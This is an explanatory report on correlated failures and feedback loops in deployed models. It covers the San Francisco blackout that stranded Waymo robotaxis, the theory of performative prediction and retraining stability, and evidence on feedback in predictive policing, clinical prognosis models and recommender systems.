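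Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in the place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about the kinds of fatal crash that human drivers have. But driverless cars sometimes stop at a junction to wait for advice from a call centre, and records of human crashes can't show what happens then because human drivers don't do this.

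A simulator can reveal a danger even if it is wrong about other things. If it shows a failure, engineers can check whether the failure is physically possible and fix it. They learn much less from a test that shows no failures. They can also test the simulator itself. Hakim and Agrawal ran the altered Fiona at two finer resolutions and got slightly weaker storms in nearly the same place. All three versions share the same basic design, so a model built by another team would be a stronger check. To find scenarios they have overlooked, engineers can ask ambulance crews or power companies what usually goes wrong.

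### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark across nearly a third of the city. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in the city.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also asks a remote worker, who can advise it but doesn't steer it, to confirm that it should go. These checks had worked in smaller outages. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions in one day during a larger power outage. But so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and cars stood in the road waiting for answers. Waymo had introduced the checks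 as a precaution when its fleet was small.

Waymo executives later told a city hearing that about 70 remote workers were on duty at any time for the entire fleet, and that the system was overwhelmed. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* also says the cars lost contact with the company when the mobile network failed. That differs from Waymo's explanation, but both problems may have occurred. In either case, one event cut many cars off from help at once.

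There were 63 reports of cars stopped in junctions, but a Fast Company investigation, summarised in GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, found that robotaxis had stopped for two minutes or longer nearly 1,600 times. People had to move about 60 of the cars by hand. One car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and another held up firefighters on their way to the burning substation. Emergency dispatchers phoned Waymo 31 times and spent almost three hours on the line.

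Waymo suspended the service that evening at the mayor's request and resumed it the next afternoon. In January, the company's lawyer refused to tell the state regulator how many cars had stalled, calling the number a trade secret, according to SFist's *Waymo Safety Concerns During Emergencies Being Discussed In SF Hearing* (2026).

### Why testing each car separately missed the problem

A test of one car at one dark junction would probably have gone well. The car would have stopped, sent a confirmation request to a remote worker, received an answer within seconds and driven on. Repeating this test thousands of times would have produced an excellent record, because each time the remote workers would have had almost nothing else to do.

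Suppose 1,000 cars each need one minute of help about every two hours, at unrelated times. On average, about 8 workers are busy, and a team of 70 will practically never be fully occupied. Now suppose a blackout makes every car ask for help after five minutes of driving. The team can answer 70 requests a minute, so each car gets an answer only once every

1,000 ÷ 70 ≈ 14 minutes.

Each car spends five of those minutes driving, one getting help and about eight stopped in the road. At any moment, more than half the fleet is waiting. The cars' software is the same in both cases, and each request still takes a minute. These figures are invented, apart from the size of the team, but they show how a system can handle small outages perfectly and fail in a large one.

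The real situation can be worse than calculated, because waiting cars block other cars. Smith, a law professor, observes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some of the robotaxis were blocking one another. Staff may then have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the support system treats each car as independent.

The rule of three is wrong in the same way when the trials aren't independent. A thousand cars in one blackout are closer to one trial than to a thousand. Even if the correlation between any two cars' failures is only 0.01, 1,000 cars provide about as much information on the failure rate as 91 independent ones.

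*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates how many times a chatbot will fail in deployment by multiplying its failure rate by the number of queries, and warns that this treats the queries as independent. If the failure rate is right, the estimate is right on average even when the queries aren't independent. But 3,000 failures spread over a year are a different problem from 3,000 in the same hour, and the estimate is the same for both.

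A power cut was foreseeable without extreme value theory. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Axios that it was "not an edge case" because California loses power all the time. Smith and a colleague, Matt Wansley, had already called for emergency plans that cover lost communications and overwhelmed remote workers. A suitable test would have been to send the support centre a thousand simulated requests at once, then repeat it with the mobile network down. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety, suggested that Waymo hold mock disaster drills and invite city officials.

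### Other unusual conditions in 2026

After the blackout, Waymo began giving its cars information about regional power cuts so they could cross dark junctions more decisively. It also told the city that it had created a system to identify the most urgent requests, according to SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*. These changes address the cause of the December backlog, but several cars can also get stuck at once for other reasons. During the Fourth of July celebrations, Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco, according to Popa's *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (2026). *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reports that the mayor then asked California for statewide rules on robotaxis during major events and emergencies.

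A shared software fault can have a similar effect. *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* (Hively, 2026) describes a malfunction that stopped at least 100 robotaxis in Wuhan, China.

On 20 April, an empty Waymo car drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio, and the water swept it into a creek, according to WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026). Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) explains that on faster roads, the software could detect standing water and slow down without stopping. Waymo restricted where its cars could go in bad weather and recalled 3,791 vehicles to update their software.

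A car still drove into a flooded street in Atlanta later. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that Waymo paused its San Francisco service on 18 November after heavy rain left cars stuck in the streets. Some of these cars may have stopped to avoid water. Stopping is safer for a passenger than driving into a creek, but it can still block a road.

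Waymo also had difficulty fixing how its cars drive near roadworks. In June, it recalled 3,871 cars after at least 13 incidents in which one entered a closed stretch of freeway, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026). In November, California barred the company from the state's freeways after a series of incidents in construction zones. Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide and issued two more recalls, which covered all 4,488 of its vehicles, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other followed a collision in which a car had obeyed a police officer's hand signals until something briefly hid the officer from view.

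Federal investigators are also examining a software update from late 2025 meant to stop Waymo's cars from passing stopped school buses. Most of the known violations happened after the update, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

These cases show that fixing only the failure that has just happened is not enough. After the San Antonio flood, engineers could have varied the depth of the water, the speed of the road and the number of cars affected, and tested the new software on every combination before the next storm. The cases are consistent with Waymo's figure of 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, because the closed-freeway incidents behind the November recall caused no reported collisions or injuries, and a car that blocks an ambulance for 40 minutes doesn't appear in crash statistics.

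## When does a deployed model change the data it is judged and retrained on?

Robotaxis that stop at dark junctions create traffic jams that other robotaxis then have to drive through. Models that score borrowers, patients or neighbourhoods also affect their surroundings, usually more slowly, and the effects enter the records used to judge and retrain them. Retraining is the usual remedy for drift that comes from outside. But if the model itself causes the drift, each new version changes the data again, and repeated retraining can converge, cycle or diverge.

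### Three channels

A prediction can change what people do. *When Predictions Shape Reality* gives the example of models that estimate a hospital patient's chance of dying. If doctors respond to a high estimate by withdrawing life-saving treatment, the patient dies and the estimate looks correct, which makes it a self-fulfilling prediction. A prediction can also be self-defeating, meaning it makes itself less likely to come true, as when a navigation app recommends an empty road and drivers fill it.

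A decision can also determine which outcomes get recorded, even if it changes nobody's behaviour. This gives lenders selective labels, and police discover crimes mainly where they patrol.

Finally, a model's output can become a later input. A bank might store this year's risk score in a customer's file and use the file to calculate next year's score, so a mistake in the old score can affect the new one. The same thing happens when text from a language model ends up in the training data of later models.

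Feedback is positive if the loop amplifies a deviation and negative if it damps one. Self-fulfilling predictions generally produce positive feedback, and self-defeating ones negative feedback. Positive feedback runs away only if it is strong enough.

### A loop with one number

Suppose a video site predicts how many minutes people will spend on a video, and displays the video more prominently if the prediction is high. With a prediction of zero, people would watch for 10 minutes on average. Each predicted minute adds b minutes, so a prediction of θ leads to an average of

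10 + bθ.

Each time the site retrains, it sets θ to the last average. The table starts from θ = 0.

| Strength of feedback | 1st average | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0.5 | 10 | 15 | 17.5 | 18.75 | settles at 20 |
| b = 1.2 | 10 | 22 | 36.4 | 53.7 | grows without limit |
| b = −0.5 | 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 6.25 | settles at 6.67 |

With b = 0.5, the site ends up predicting 20 minutes, and people watch for 20 minutes. A test on fresh data would find no average error, although the prediction causes half of the viewing time. The loop also doubles the effect of any outside change on viewing time. If the video improved so that people would watch it for 11 minutes instead of 10 without promotion, the final average would rise by 2 minutes. With b = −0.5, it would rise by only 0.67 minutes.

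With b = 1.2, the video's length would eventually limit the growth, so the final figure would depend on that length rather than on how much people like the video.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the final value by b. Removing 99% of the initial distance takes 7 rounds when b is 0.5 and 44 when b is 0.9. A lender that waits two years for the outcomes of each round would need 14 years to complete 7 rounds, and its customers would change for other reasons in the meantime.

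Chance errors also feed back through the loop, a central problem in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*. If each average comes from a limited sample, its error affects the next prediction, which affects the next average. With b = 0.9, the predictions eventually stray from the stable value by typically about 2.3 times the error in a single sample's average.

### Stable and optimal models

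Perdomo and colleagues extended this reasoning to models with many parameters. They use θ for all the parameters together and D(θ) for the distribution of inputs and outcomes that results from deploying the model. An ordinary test measures a model's loss on a fixed distribution. The performative risk is

PR(θ) = average loss of model θ on data from D(θ).

Changing θ changes both the predictions and the data, which makes this quantity hard to minimise.

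A deployed model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that results from deploying it, so retraining on that data gives back the same model. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, where each model is judged on the data it would itself produce. As *Dissecting Performative Prediction* points out, a developer can check whether a model is stable by deploying it and retraining once. Checking whether it is optimal requires knowing what would happen under every other model.

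An example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues shows how the two can differ. A news site has two kinds of article. With neutral placement, visitors click on the popular kind 60% of the time and on the other kind 40%. The site places articles according to its predictions, which moves the click rate by a fifth of the difference between the prediction and 50%.

| | Predicted click rate, popular articles | Actual click rate | Average squared error |
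|---|---|---|---|
| Stable model | 62.5% | 62.5% | 0.2344 |
| Optimal model | 66.7% | 63.3% | 0.2333 |

The optimal model has the lower error even though it exaggerates the probability of a click. Clicks are easier to predict when their probability is far from 50%, and the exaggerated predictions push it further away. Retraining would undo this by lowering the prediction from 66.7% to 63.3%, which fits the resulting data better.

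Neither definition depends on whether people are better off. Suppose each patient has a 60% chance of surviving with treatment and no chance without it, and doctors treat only patients whose predicted chance is at least 50%. A model that predicts 60% is correct on average, because doctors treat the patients and 60% survive. A model that predicts 0% is also correct, because doctors treat no one and every patient dies. Both models are therefore stable, but the average squared error is 0.24 for the first and 0 for the second, so the model that leads to every patient's death is performatively optimal.

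Economists and sociologists have asked since the 1920s whether anyone can predict events that the predictions themselves influence. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that accurate predictions are always possible, no matter how they influence the outcome, but adds that accurate predictions are often undesirable.

### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

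ε < γ/β.

The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data can move when the model changes. If two models are a distance of 1 apart, the data distributions they produce are at most ε apart. The distance between distributions measures how much probability would have to move, and how far, to turn one into the other.

The other two symbols describe the loss function. The smoothness, β, is the fastest that the slope of the loss can change as the data or the model changes. When β is large, a small shift in the data can change the retrained model a lot. The strong convexity, γ, is the least that the loss curves upwards around its minimum. A larger γ limits how far the model moves when the data shifts.

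One round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two starting models by at most εβ/γ. If this number is below 1, repeated retraining brings every starting model to the same final model. For the video site with squared error, β and γ are equal and ε is the absolute value of b, so the condition holds when b is between −1 and 1.

The loss must also be smooth and strongly convex. Perdomo and colleagues give examples in which retraining never settles because just one of the conditions fails. In one, the data respond abruptly to a change in the model. Suppose an app predicts the chance that a side road will be jammed. If the prediction is 50% or lower, every driver takes the road and it jams. If the prediction is higher, nobody takes it and it stays clear. An app that retrains on the latest outcome will alternate between predicting 100% and 0% forever.

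Retraining can still settle when γ/β is exceeded, because the condition covers the worst case. Perdomo and colleagues ran a simulation with real credit records, but used a formula for how applicants would adjust some of their details, such as the number of open credit lines, to get a better score. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants adjusted slightly and failed to settle when they adjusted a lot.

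*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that even finding a stable model is PPAD-hard just past the threshold if the solution must be precise enough. Researchers believe that no method can solve every PPAD-hard problem quickly.

### Errors that shrink for the wrong reason

Feedback can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Suppose a house would have sold for £300,000, but a widely used model values it at £340,000. If the buyer and seller settle halfway between those figures, the price is £320,000 and the model's recorded error is £20,000 instead of £40,000. If they simply accept the valuation, the recorded error is zero. In either case, the next version of the model learns from the inflated sale price.

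Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024), in *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect*, treat such loops as a dynamical system, meaning a rule that turns the present state into the next one:

fₜ₊₁ = Dₜ(fₜ).

Here fₜ is the distribution of the data in round t, and Dₜ stands for everything that happens in that round, including sampling, training and people's use of the predictions. The rule can change from round to round. Veprikov and colleagues apply this to a model's errors and give conditions under which the errors shrink towards zero and others under which they spread without limit. Their experiments used synthetic data, so they show that the mechanism works but not how common it is.

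### Patrols and recorded crime

A feedback loop can run away even if nobody reacts to the model. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) shows this with an urn of coloured balls. A town has one police officer and two areas, A and B. The urn contains a red ball for every recorded crime in A and a black ball for every recorded crime in B. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If the officer discovers a crime there, they add another ball of that colour to the urn.

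If both areas have the same crime rate, the long-run split of the officer's patrols between them is random, with probabilities that depend on the balls the urn starts with. If it starts with one ball of each colour, every split from 0% to 100% is equally likely. If it starts with 60 red and 40 black, perhaps because police used to patrol A more, A ends up with 60% of patrols on average. However long the process runs, police can't learn from the records that the areas have equal crime rates.

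Now suppose a patrol discovers a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B.

| Share of patrols in B | Share of new records from B |
|---|---|
| 50% | 52.4% |
| 60% | 62.3% |
| 75% | 76.7% |
| 90% | 90.8% |

Whatever share of patrols B has, its share of new records is larger. Adding those records raises B's share of patrols, and Ensign and colleagues prove that B eventually gets every patrol. Their goal was to distribute patrols in proportion to crime, which would give B 52.4%. A police force that only wanted to discover as many crimes as possible would be right to choose B, but it could not tell if crime in A later became worse.

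B's share can take a very long time to grow. If the urn starts with 100 balls of each colour and we ignore chance, B's share reaches 60% only after about 135,000 patrols, or 370 years at one a day. The loop is faster when crime rates differ more. It is also faster when old records expire, because the urn is then smaller and each new ball has more influence. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland, California, with estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug crimes a day, and gave each ball a 1% chance of being removed each day. Over 1,000 days, the simulated force moved towards sending every patrol to the first area, although a split proportional to crime would have sent only 56.7% there.

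Residents also report crimes, whether or not an officer is nearby. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, and residents report crimes at the true rates, the loop no longer runs away. In the example with rates of 10% and 11%, B's share would settle at 53.6%, slightly above the correct 52.4%.

For discovered crimes, the correction is to discard records more often in areas that get more patrols. If B gets 90% of patrols, the police discard 90% of the crimes they discover in B and 10% of those they discover in A. The new records that remain are in the ratio

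(0.9 × 11% × 0.1) : (0.1 × 10% × 0.9) = 11 : 10,

which is the ratio of the crime rates. The patrol shares cancel out, so the urn moves back towards 52.4%. Weighting each record by one over the area's share of patrols would have the same effect, much like the importance weights for covariate shift.

This correction needs no access to the prediction software because it only filters the data going in. Ensign and colleagues tried it in a simulation of PredPol, a commercial policing system. The predictions then varied around the correct ratio instead of swinging widely between runs, though they remained noisy. In the 90% example, the filter would discard about 83% of the crimes police discovered. An area with no patrols would have no discovered crimes to reweight.

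The correction recovers the rate at which officers discover crime, which may differ from the rate at which crime happens. If officers overlook more crimes in A, the corrected urn will still send too few patrols there. The model also leaves out deterrence. If patrols prevent crime, a prediction that sends officers to an area is partly self-defeating, because the patrols change the area's true crime rate as well as its records.

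### How many models must an organisation deploy?

The navigation app could escape its cycle by choosing at random between several models. Such a mixture is stable if no single model would have done better overall on the data the mixture produced. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) proves that many ordinary learning methods, including gradient descent, lead to a stable mixture when the loss is convex, however people respond to the predictions. But the guaranteed upper bound on the gap in loss between the mixture and the best single model shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of deployments, so getting it down to 0.01 takes on the order of 10,000 deployments.

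Data are often cheaper than deployments. A large social media platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, therefore looked for a method that needs fewer releases. For a model with d parameters and a permitted gap of a, they proved that roughly

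d × log(1/a)

deployments are enough. They also proved that when a is small compared with 1/d, no method can manage with many fewer in the worst case.

Each deployment shows which direction of change would reduce the loss, so the method can rule out about half of the remaining candidates. For the side road, the app first predicts a 50% chance of a jam. The road jams, so the app rules out lower predictions. It then predicts 75%, the road stays clear, and it rules out higher ones. After seven deployments, only the range from 50% to 50.8% is left. The app can then choose randomly between those two predictions each day, and the road jams on half the days. The best single prediction for those days is 50%, which has an average squared error of 0.25. The random choice has an error of 0.254, so retraining would improve the app very little.

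The mixture stops the app from repeatedly reacting to its own effects on traffic, but it doesn't improve the traffic, and the road still jams on half the days.

For a lender with 20 parameters and a permitted gap of 0.01, the formula gives 20 × log(100) ≈ 92 deployments, not counting the constants and smaller factors that the theorem leaves out. Even at a few dozen releases a year, that would take years. If the feedback is weak enough to meet the older condition, the lender can average the parameters of the models in the mixture to get a single stable model.

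### What does retraining select for?

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asks what remains after many rounds of retraining when the model strongly influences the data. He assumes that each outcome is the sum of a part that doesn't depend on the model, which he calls the stable signal, and a part proportional to the model's prediction. The video site fits this description, with 10 as the stable signal and b as the strength of the feedback.

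Suppose watching time depends 10% on a video's quality and 90% on the last prediction. Video A has a quality of 10 and a prediction of 10. Video B has a quality of 8, but the first model predicted 20. Each retraining removes a tenth of the distance between a video's prediction and its quality, so B's prediction falls to 18.8, then 17.7, and eventually approaches 8. B's prediction stays above A's until the 18th retraining, which takes about four months if the site retrains weekly and 18 years if it retrains yearly.

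If b is above 1, the site can still stop the growth with regularisation, a penalty on large predictions. Hardt's penalty divides each new prediction by 1 + δ, and retraining then settles as long as b is smaller than 1 + δ. With b = 1.2 and δ = 0.5, the prediction for the original video settles at

10 / (1.5 − 1.2) ≈ 33.3 minutes,

while people actually watch for 50. A video with half the stable signal gets half the prediction, 16.7 minutes. Both predictions are too low, but their order is right. Hardt concludes that retraining preserves the ranking of the alternatives rather than the numbers.

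Three consecutive predictions are enough to measure the feedback, even if the predictions are growing without limit. In the sequence 10, 22, 36.4, the increases are 12 and 14.4, so the feedback strength is b = 14.4 / 12 = 1.2. Subtracting 1.2 × 10 from 22 gives the stable signal, 10. This method fails if the outside world changes between rounds, because the calculation can't separate that change from the feedback.

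Hardt's optimistic result does not apply to the urn model, because it assumes that some of the data is independent of what the deployed model decides. In the urn model, the crime discovered in an area is the area's share of patrols multiplied by its crime rate, so all of it depends on the patrols. Reports from residents don't depend on patrols, which is why adding them prevents runaway feedback. Hardt also assumes that every kind of case stays in the data, which is false when a lender refuses everyone in some group.

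The ranking can also be wrong if feedback is stronger for some items than for others. A video with a stable signal of 10 and b = 0.2 settles at 12.5, while one with a stable signal of 8 and b = 0.6 settles at 20. Retraining converges for both videos, but the worse one ranks higher.

### How realistic are the assumptions?

Farina and Perdomo say the requirement that data respond smoothly to the model is plainly false in practice, because doctors and schools act on cutoffs. They cite evidence from Wisconsin public schools, where the chance of graduating jumps at the predicted score below which pupils get help. This is a good objection when many people receive the same prediction, like the drivers in the navigation example. It is weaker when scores are spread out, because a small change to a school's model then moves only a few pupils across the cutoff. Those pupils' chances change a lot, but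 the data for the whole school change only a little.

Using a mixture of models avoids the smoothness requirement but has drawbacks. Two identical applicants could get different decisions because the lender drew a different model for each, which would be hard to justify to the rejected applicant. The guarantees also require a convex loss, and the losses of deep neural networks aren't convex in their parameters. Farina and Perdomo give a simple non-convex example in which every mixture is far from stable.

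The basic theory also assumes that the data depend only on the current model, not on earlier ones. In practice, loan applicants need time to learn what a lender rewards, and a default stays on their credit file long after the lender has replaced the model that set their interest rate. Researchers have extended the theory to cover the effects of earlier models, usually by adding conditions on how quickly or smoothly people respond. A developer who could simulate people's responses accurately could test the whole feedback loop before launch, but most developers learn how people respond only by deploying models.

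Most organisations' data also depends on other organisations' models. If one bank starts refusing risky applicants, some of them will apply to its competitors, whose models then score a different population. Those banks retrain and change their own rules, which alters who applies to the first bank.

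## Where have feedback loops been found, and how are they detected?

Researchers can program both links of a feedback loop into a simulation, the model's effect on the data and the data's effect on the model. Studies of deployed systems have mostly measured only the first link.

### Policing

The best-known evidence on policing comes from a simulation. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) compared drug arrests in Oakland, California, with an estimate of where drug users lived, based on a national health survey. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas.

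Lum and Isaac then ran police records of drug crime through an algorithm that PredPol, a large American vendor, had published. The algorithm divides a city into squares and predicts each square's crime rate at time t as

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)),

where μ is the square's background rate and the tᵢ are the times of earlier recorded crimes there. Each recorded crime immediately raises the predicted rate by θω, and ω sets how quickly this rise fades. Patrols sent to the highest-rated squares in 2011 would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal.

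Biased records alone can produce that disparity. To add feedback, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would record 20% more crime in each targeted square, and gave those extra crimes to the algorithm. The predicted gap between targeted squares and the others became wider than without the extra crimes. Because the 20% is an assumption, the simulation shows only what follows if patrols find more crime. The Markup (2021) also points out that the study didn't use predictions from a real deployment.

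Critics objected that PredPol learns from crime reports, not arrests. Lum replied in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland data were a version of the police's crime reports. The objection is still partly valid, because victims report most burglaries, while police usually learn about drug possession by looking for it.

Other simulations suggest that the result depends on the city and the data. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2022 experiment in which Chapman and colleagues started with crimes spread at random. PredPol's algorithm produced hot spots within 48 simulated days, but none formed when the researchers removed the feedback. Another study, set in Bogotá, found that relying on victims' reports also causes bias, because people in some districts report a smaller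 share of the crimes they suffer.

Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore to compare predictive software with traditional hot-spot policing, which sends officers to places with many past crimes. Both produced feedback loops. The predictive software was fairer and more accurate on average over the 300 days, but its bias grew faster. In some runs the loop sent more officers to white neighbourhoods, the opposite of the Oakland result.

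*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) provides field evidence from an American jurisdiction of over a million people that used PredPol to predict crime. Officers received maps marked with 500-by-500-foot boxes and patrolled the boxes between calls. In November 2019 the police added two kinds of burglary to the crimes PredPol predicted, which changed the boxes on the maps. The software kept calculating the old boxes in the background, so Jabri could compare boxes that officers saw with similar ones they didn't.

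Serious property and violent crime fell by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes, or nearly 30%, and didn't seem to move to neighbouring boxes. But calls about gunshots rose by about 0.5 per 1,000, and there was weaker evidence that traffic incidents rose too. Gunshot calls were among PredPol's inputs, so this part of the feedback was positive. Most of the serious crimes were also inputs, but patrols reduced them, so that part was negative. If the software gave every record equal weight, the negative part was larger. Jabri concludes that the direction of the loop depends on which crimes the software uses.

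Even where patrols prevented crime, their effects differed by race. Arrests of white people for serious violent crime fell, but arrests of Black people did not fall proportionally. Jabri's study was a quasi-experiment, meaning that it relied on a change Jabri didn't control, and it had no data on where officers actually drove. It measured how patrols affected records but didn't follow those records through later rounds of prediction.

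The main counter-evidence is a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between 2011 and 2013. Each day, officers received a map from either the algorithm or a human analyst, chosen at random. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) found no significant difference in the ethnic mix of arrests between algorithm days and analyst days. Officers made about twice as many arrests in the areas marked by the algorithm as in those marked by analysts, but the algorithm's areas also had more crime, and arrests per crime were similar or lower there.

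Brantingham and Mohler were founders of PredPol, but the random assignment makes the trial good, if narrow, evidence that the algorithm didn't noticeably change the ethnic mix of arrests compared with the analysts' choices. Those choices could themselves have been biased. The trial used reported burglaries and car crime, and according to the paper, the result might be worse with arrests or crimes that officers have discretion to pursue.

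Semsar and colleagues add that the trial didn't examine long-term feedback. This would have been difficult because the algorithm and the analysts took turns in the same divisions, so crimes recorded on the algorithm's days could influence the analysts' later maps, and vice versa. To measure the loop, police would have to assign each district entirely to one method for months and keep the records separate.

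*The Disparate Impact of Predictive Policing Software* (The Markup, 2021), a larger observational study, examined 5.9 million predictions that PredPol delivered to dozens of American police forces. It found that targeted neighbourhoods differed persistently from others in race and income. Feedback could produce this pattern, but so could biased records or real differences in crime.

### Medicine

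The medical evidence is mainly theory and simulation. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that wants to reduce its use of radiotherapy near the end of life, so it treats only the patients whom a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours usually die sooner, so they lose the treatment, even though they benefit most from it because fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

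Suppose there are 500 patients with slow-growing tumours and 500 with fast-growing ones. Of the slow group, 60% survive six months with or without treatment. Of the fast group, 40% survive with treatment and 20% without it. The hospital used to treat everyone, so 300 + 200 = 500 patients survived. Under the new policy, the fast group goes untreated, so 300 + 100 = 400 survive.

The model's AUC nevertheless improves. For a model that gives only two different scores, here one for each type of tumour,

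AUC = ½ × sensitivity + ½ × specificity.

Sensitivity here is the share of survivors whose tumours were slow-growing, and specificity is the share of non-survivors whose tumours were fast-growing. Both were 60% under the old policy. Under the new policy, sensitivity is 300/400 = 75% and specificity is 400/600 = 67%, so the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71.

The reverse can happen when a hospital treats the patients at highest risk. Suppose 500 people have a 40% risk of a heart attack and 500 have a 10% risk, and a model leads doctors to give the first group a drug that halves their risk.

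| | Radiotherapy only for those expected to live longest | Drug for those at highest risk of a heart attack |
|---|---|---|
| AUC before the model guides treatment | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| AUC afterwards | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Effect on patients | 100 more deaths within six months | 100 fewer heart attacks |

A hospital that judged both models by AUC would keep the harmful one and might withdraw the helpful one.

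It could also check calibration, which is whether predicted probabilities match what happens. This would reveal a change in both cases, because the model predicted 40% for the affected group and the actual figure is now 20%. But retraining the radiotherapy model would lower its prediction to 20%, making it look even more reasonable to withhold treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model calibrated before deployment stays calibrated only if using it makes no difference to outcomes, so perfect calibration before and after would be a sign that the model was useless for choosing treatment.

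The study's proofs assume that doctors previously treated everyone or no one, and that the model divides patients into only two groups. In simulations, the AUC of some harmful models rose even without extreme treatment effects, sometimes by more than 0.1. The study used no patient data. Doctors use some scores in the way it describes, such as the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which helps them avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook. This shows that the risk is realistic, but not that the score has harmed anyone.

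*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, *Lancet Digital Health*, 2025) describes a hypothetical feedback loop that develops when a model is retrained. A hospital offers ECMO, a machine that does the work of the lungs, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model predicts a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. They don't get ECMO, more of them die, and the retrained model predicts a 0% chance. If ECMO later improved enough to save such patients, the hospital couldn't learn this from its own records.

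A prediction can prevent learning even when it doesn't change the outcome. If doctors withhold ECMO because of a poor prediction, and the patient would have died anyway, they still can't learn from the case whether ECMO would have helped. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* presents this loss of learning as the core problem. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and looking for patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prediction. These patients are informative, but doctors probably had reasons for treating them, so they may differ from untreated patients.

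### Recommender systems

A recommender system chooses what people see and learns from what they click, so its normal operation creates a feedback loop. The risk is that this loop will narrow each person's choices or steer everyone towards the same popular items.

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018) simulated users and repeatedly retrained recommenders on the users' choices. The users' behaviour became more alike, but they were no better off. The researchers could see this because they had set the users' true preferences, which a real company can't observe.

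*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) describes a field experiment at Spotify with more mixed results. Randomly chosen users got podcast recommendations based on the music they listened to, while others got podcasts popular with people of similar age and background. Personalised recommendations increased podcast listening by about 29%. They made each person's listening about 12% less diverse, but increased the diversity of podcasts across all users by about 6%.

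The experiment therefore found that personalisation narrowed the range of podcasts each person played but didn't concentrate listeners on the same hits. The second result offers limited reassurance, because the comparison group was getting a list of popular podcasts. Personalisation also changed what people played in parts of the app outside the experiment. If Spotify trained later models on that listening, the recommendations would have affected data that looked independent of them. The experiment didn't test what happens after many rounds of retraining.

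Narrower recommendations don't necessarily change people's opinions. In experiments with nearly 9,000 people on a site resembling YouTube, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that short exposure to one-sided political recommendations had only limited effects on political attitudes. The experiments did not measure how recommendations affect what people watch over years.

### Why ordinary monitoring misses a loop

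Most monitors compare predictions with outcomes or new data with old. The first comparison misses a self-fulfilling prediction because the model helped to make it true. The second misses a loop that has settled because the data have stopped changing. If the data do change, the comparison doesn't show whether the model or the outside world caused the change.

Xie, Zhang and Cheung (2026), in *When Prediction Shapes the Future*, give the example of a shop whose model predicts that a product will run out. The manager orders more, and sales stay level. At another shop, sales stay level because demand never varied. The two shops can have identical sales records, so no calculation on those records alone can tell the shops apart.

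Xie and colleagues recommend storing each forecast with the model version, the rule that turned it into an action, the action itself and any human override. With these records, the manager can see that an order followed the forecast, but not what would have happened without the order. One way to find out is to vary the model's influence at random and compare the results.

### Leaving a random group untouched

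The most direct test keeps the model away from some cases:

1. Before anyone sees a prediction, choose a random group whose treatment the model won't influence.
2. Calculate predictions for this group too, but hide them from the people making decisions.
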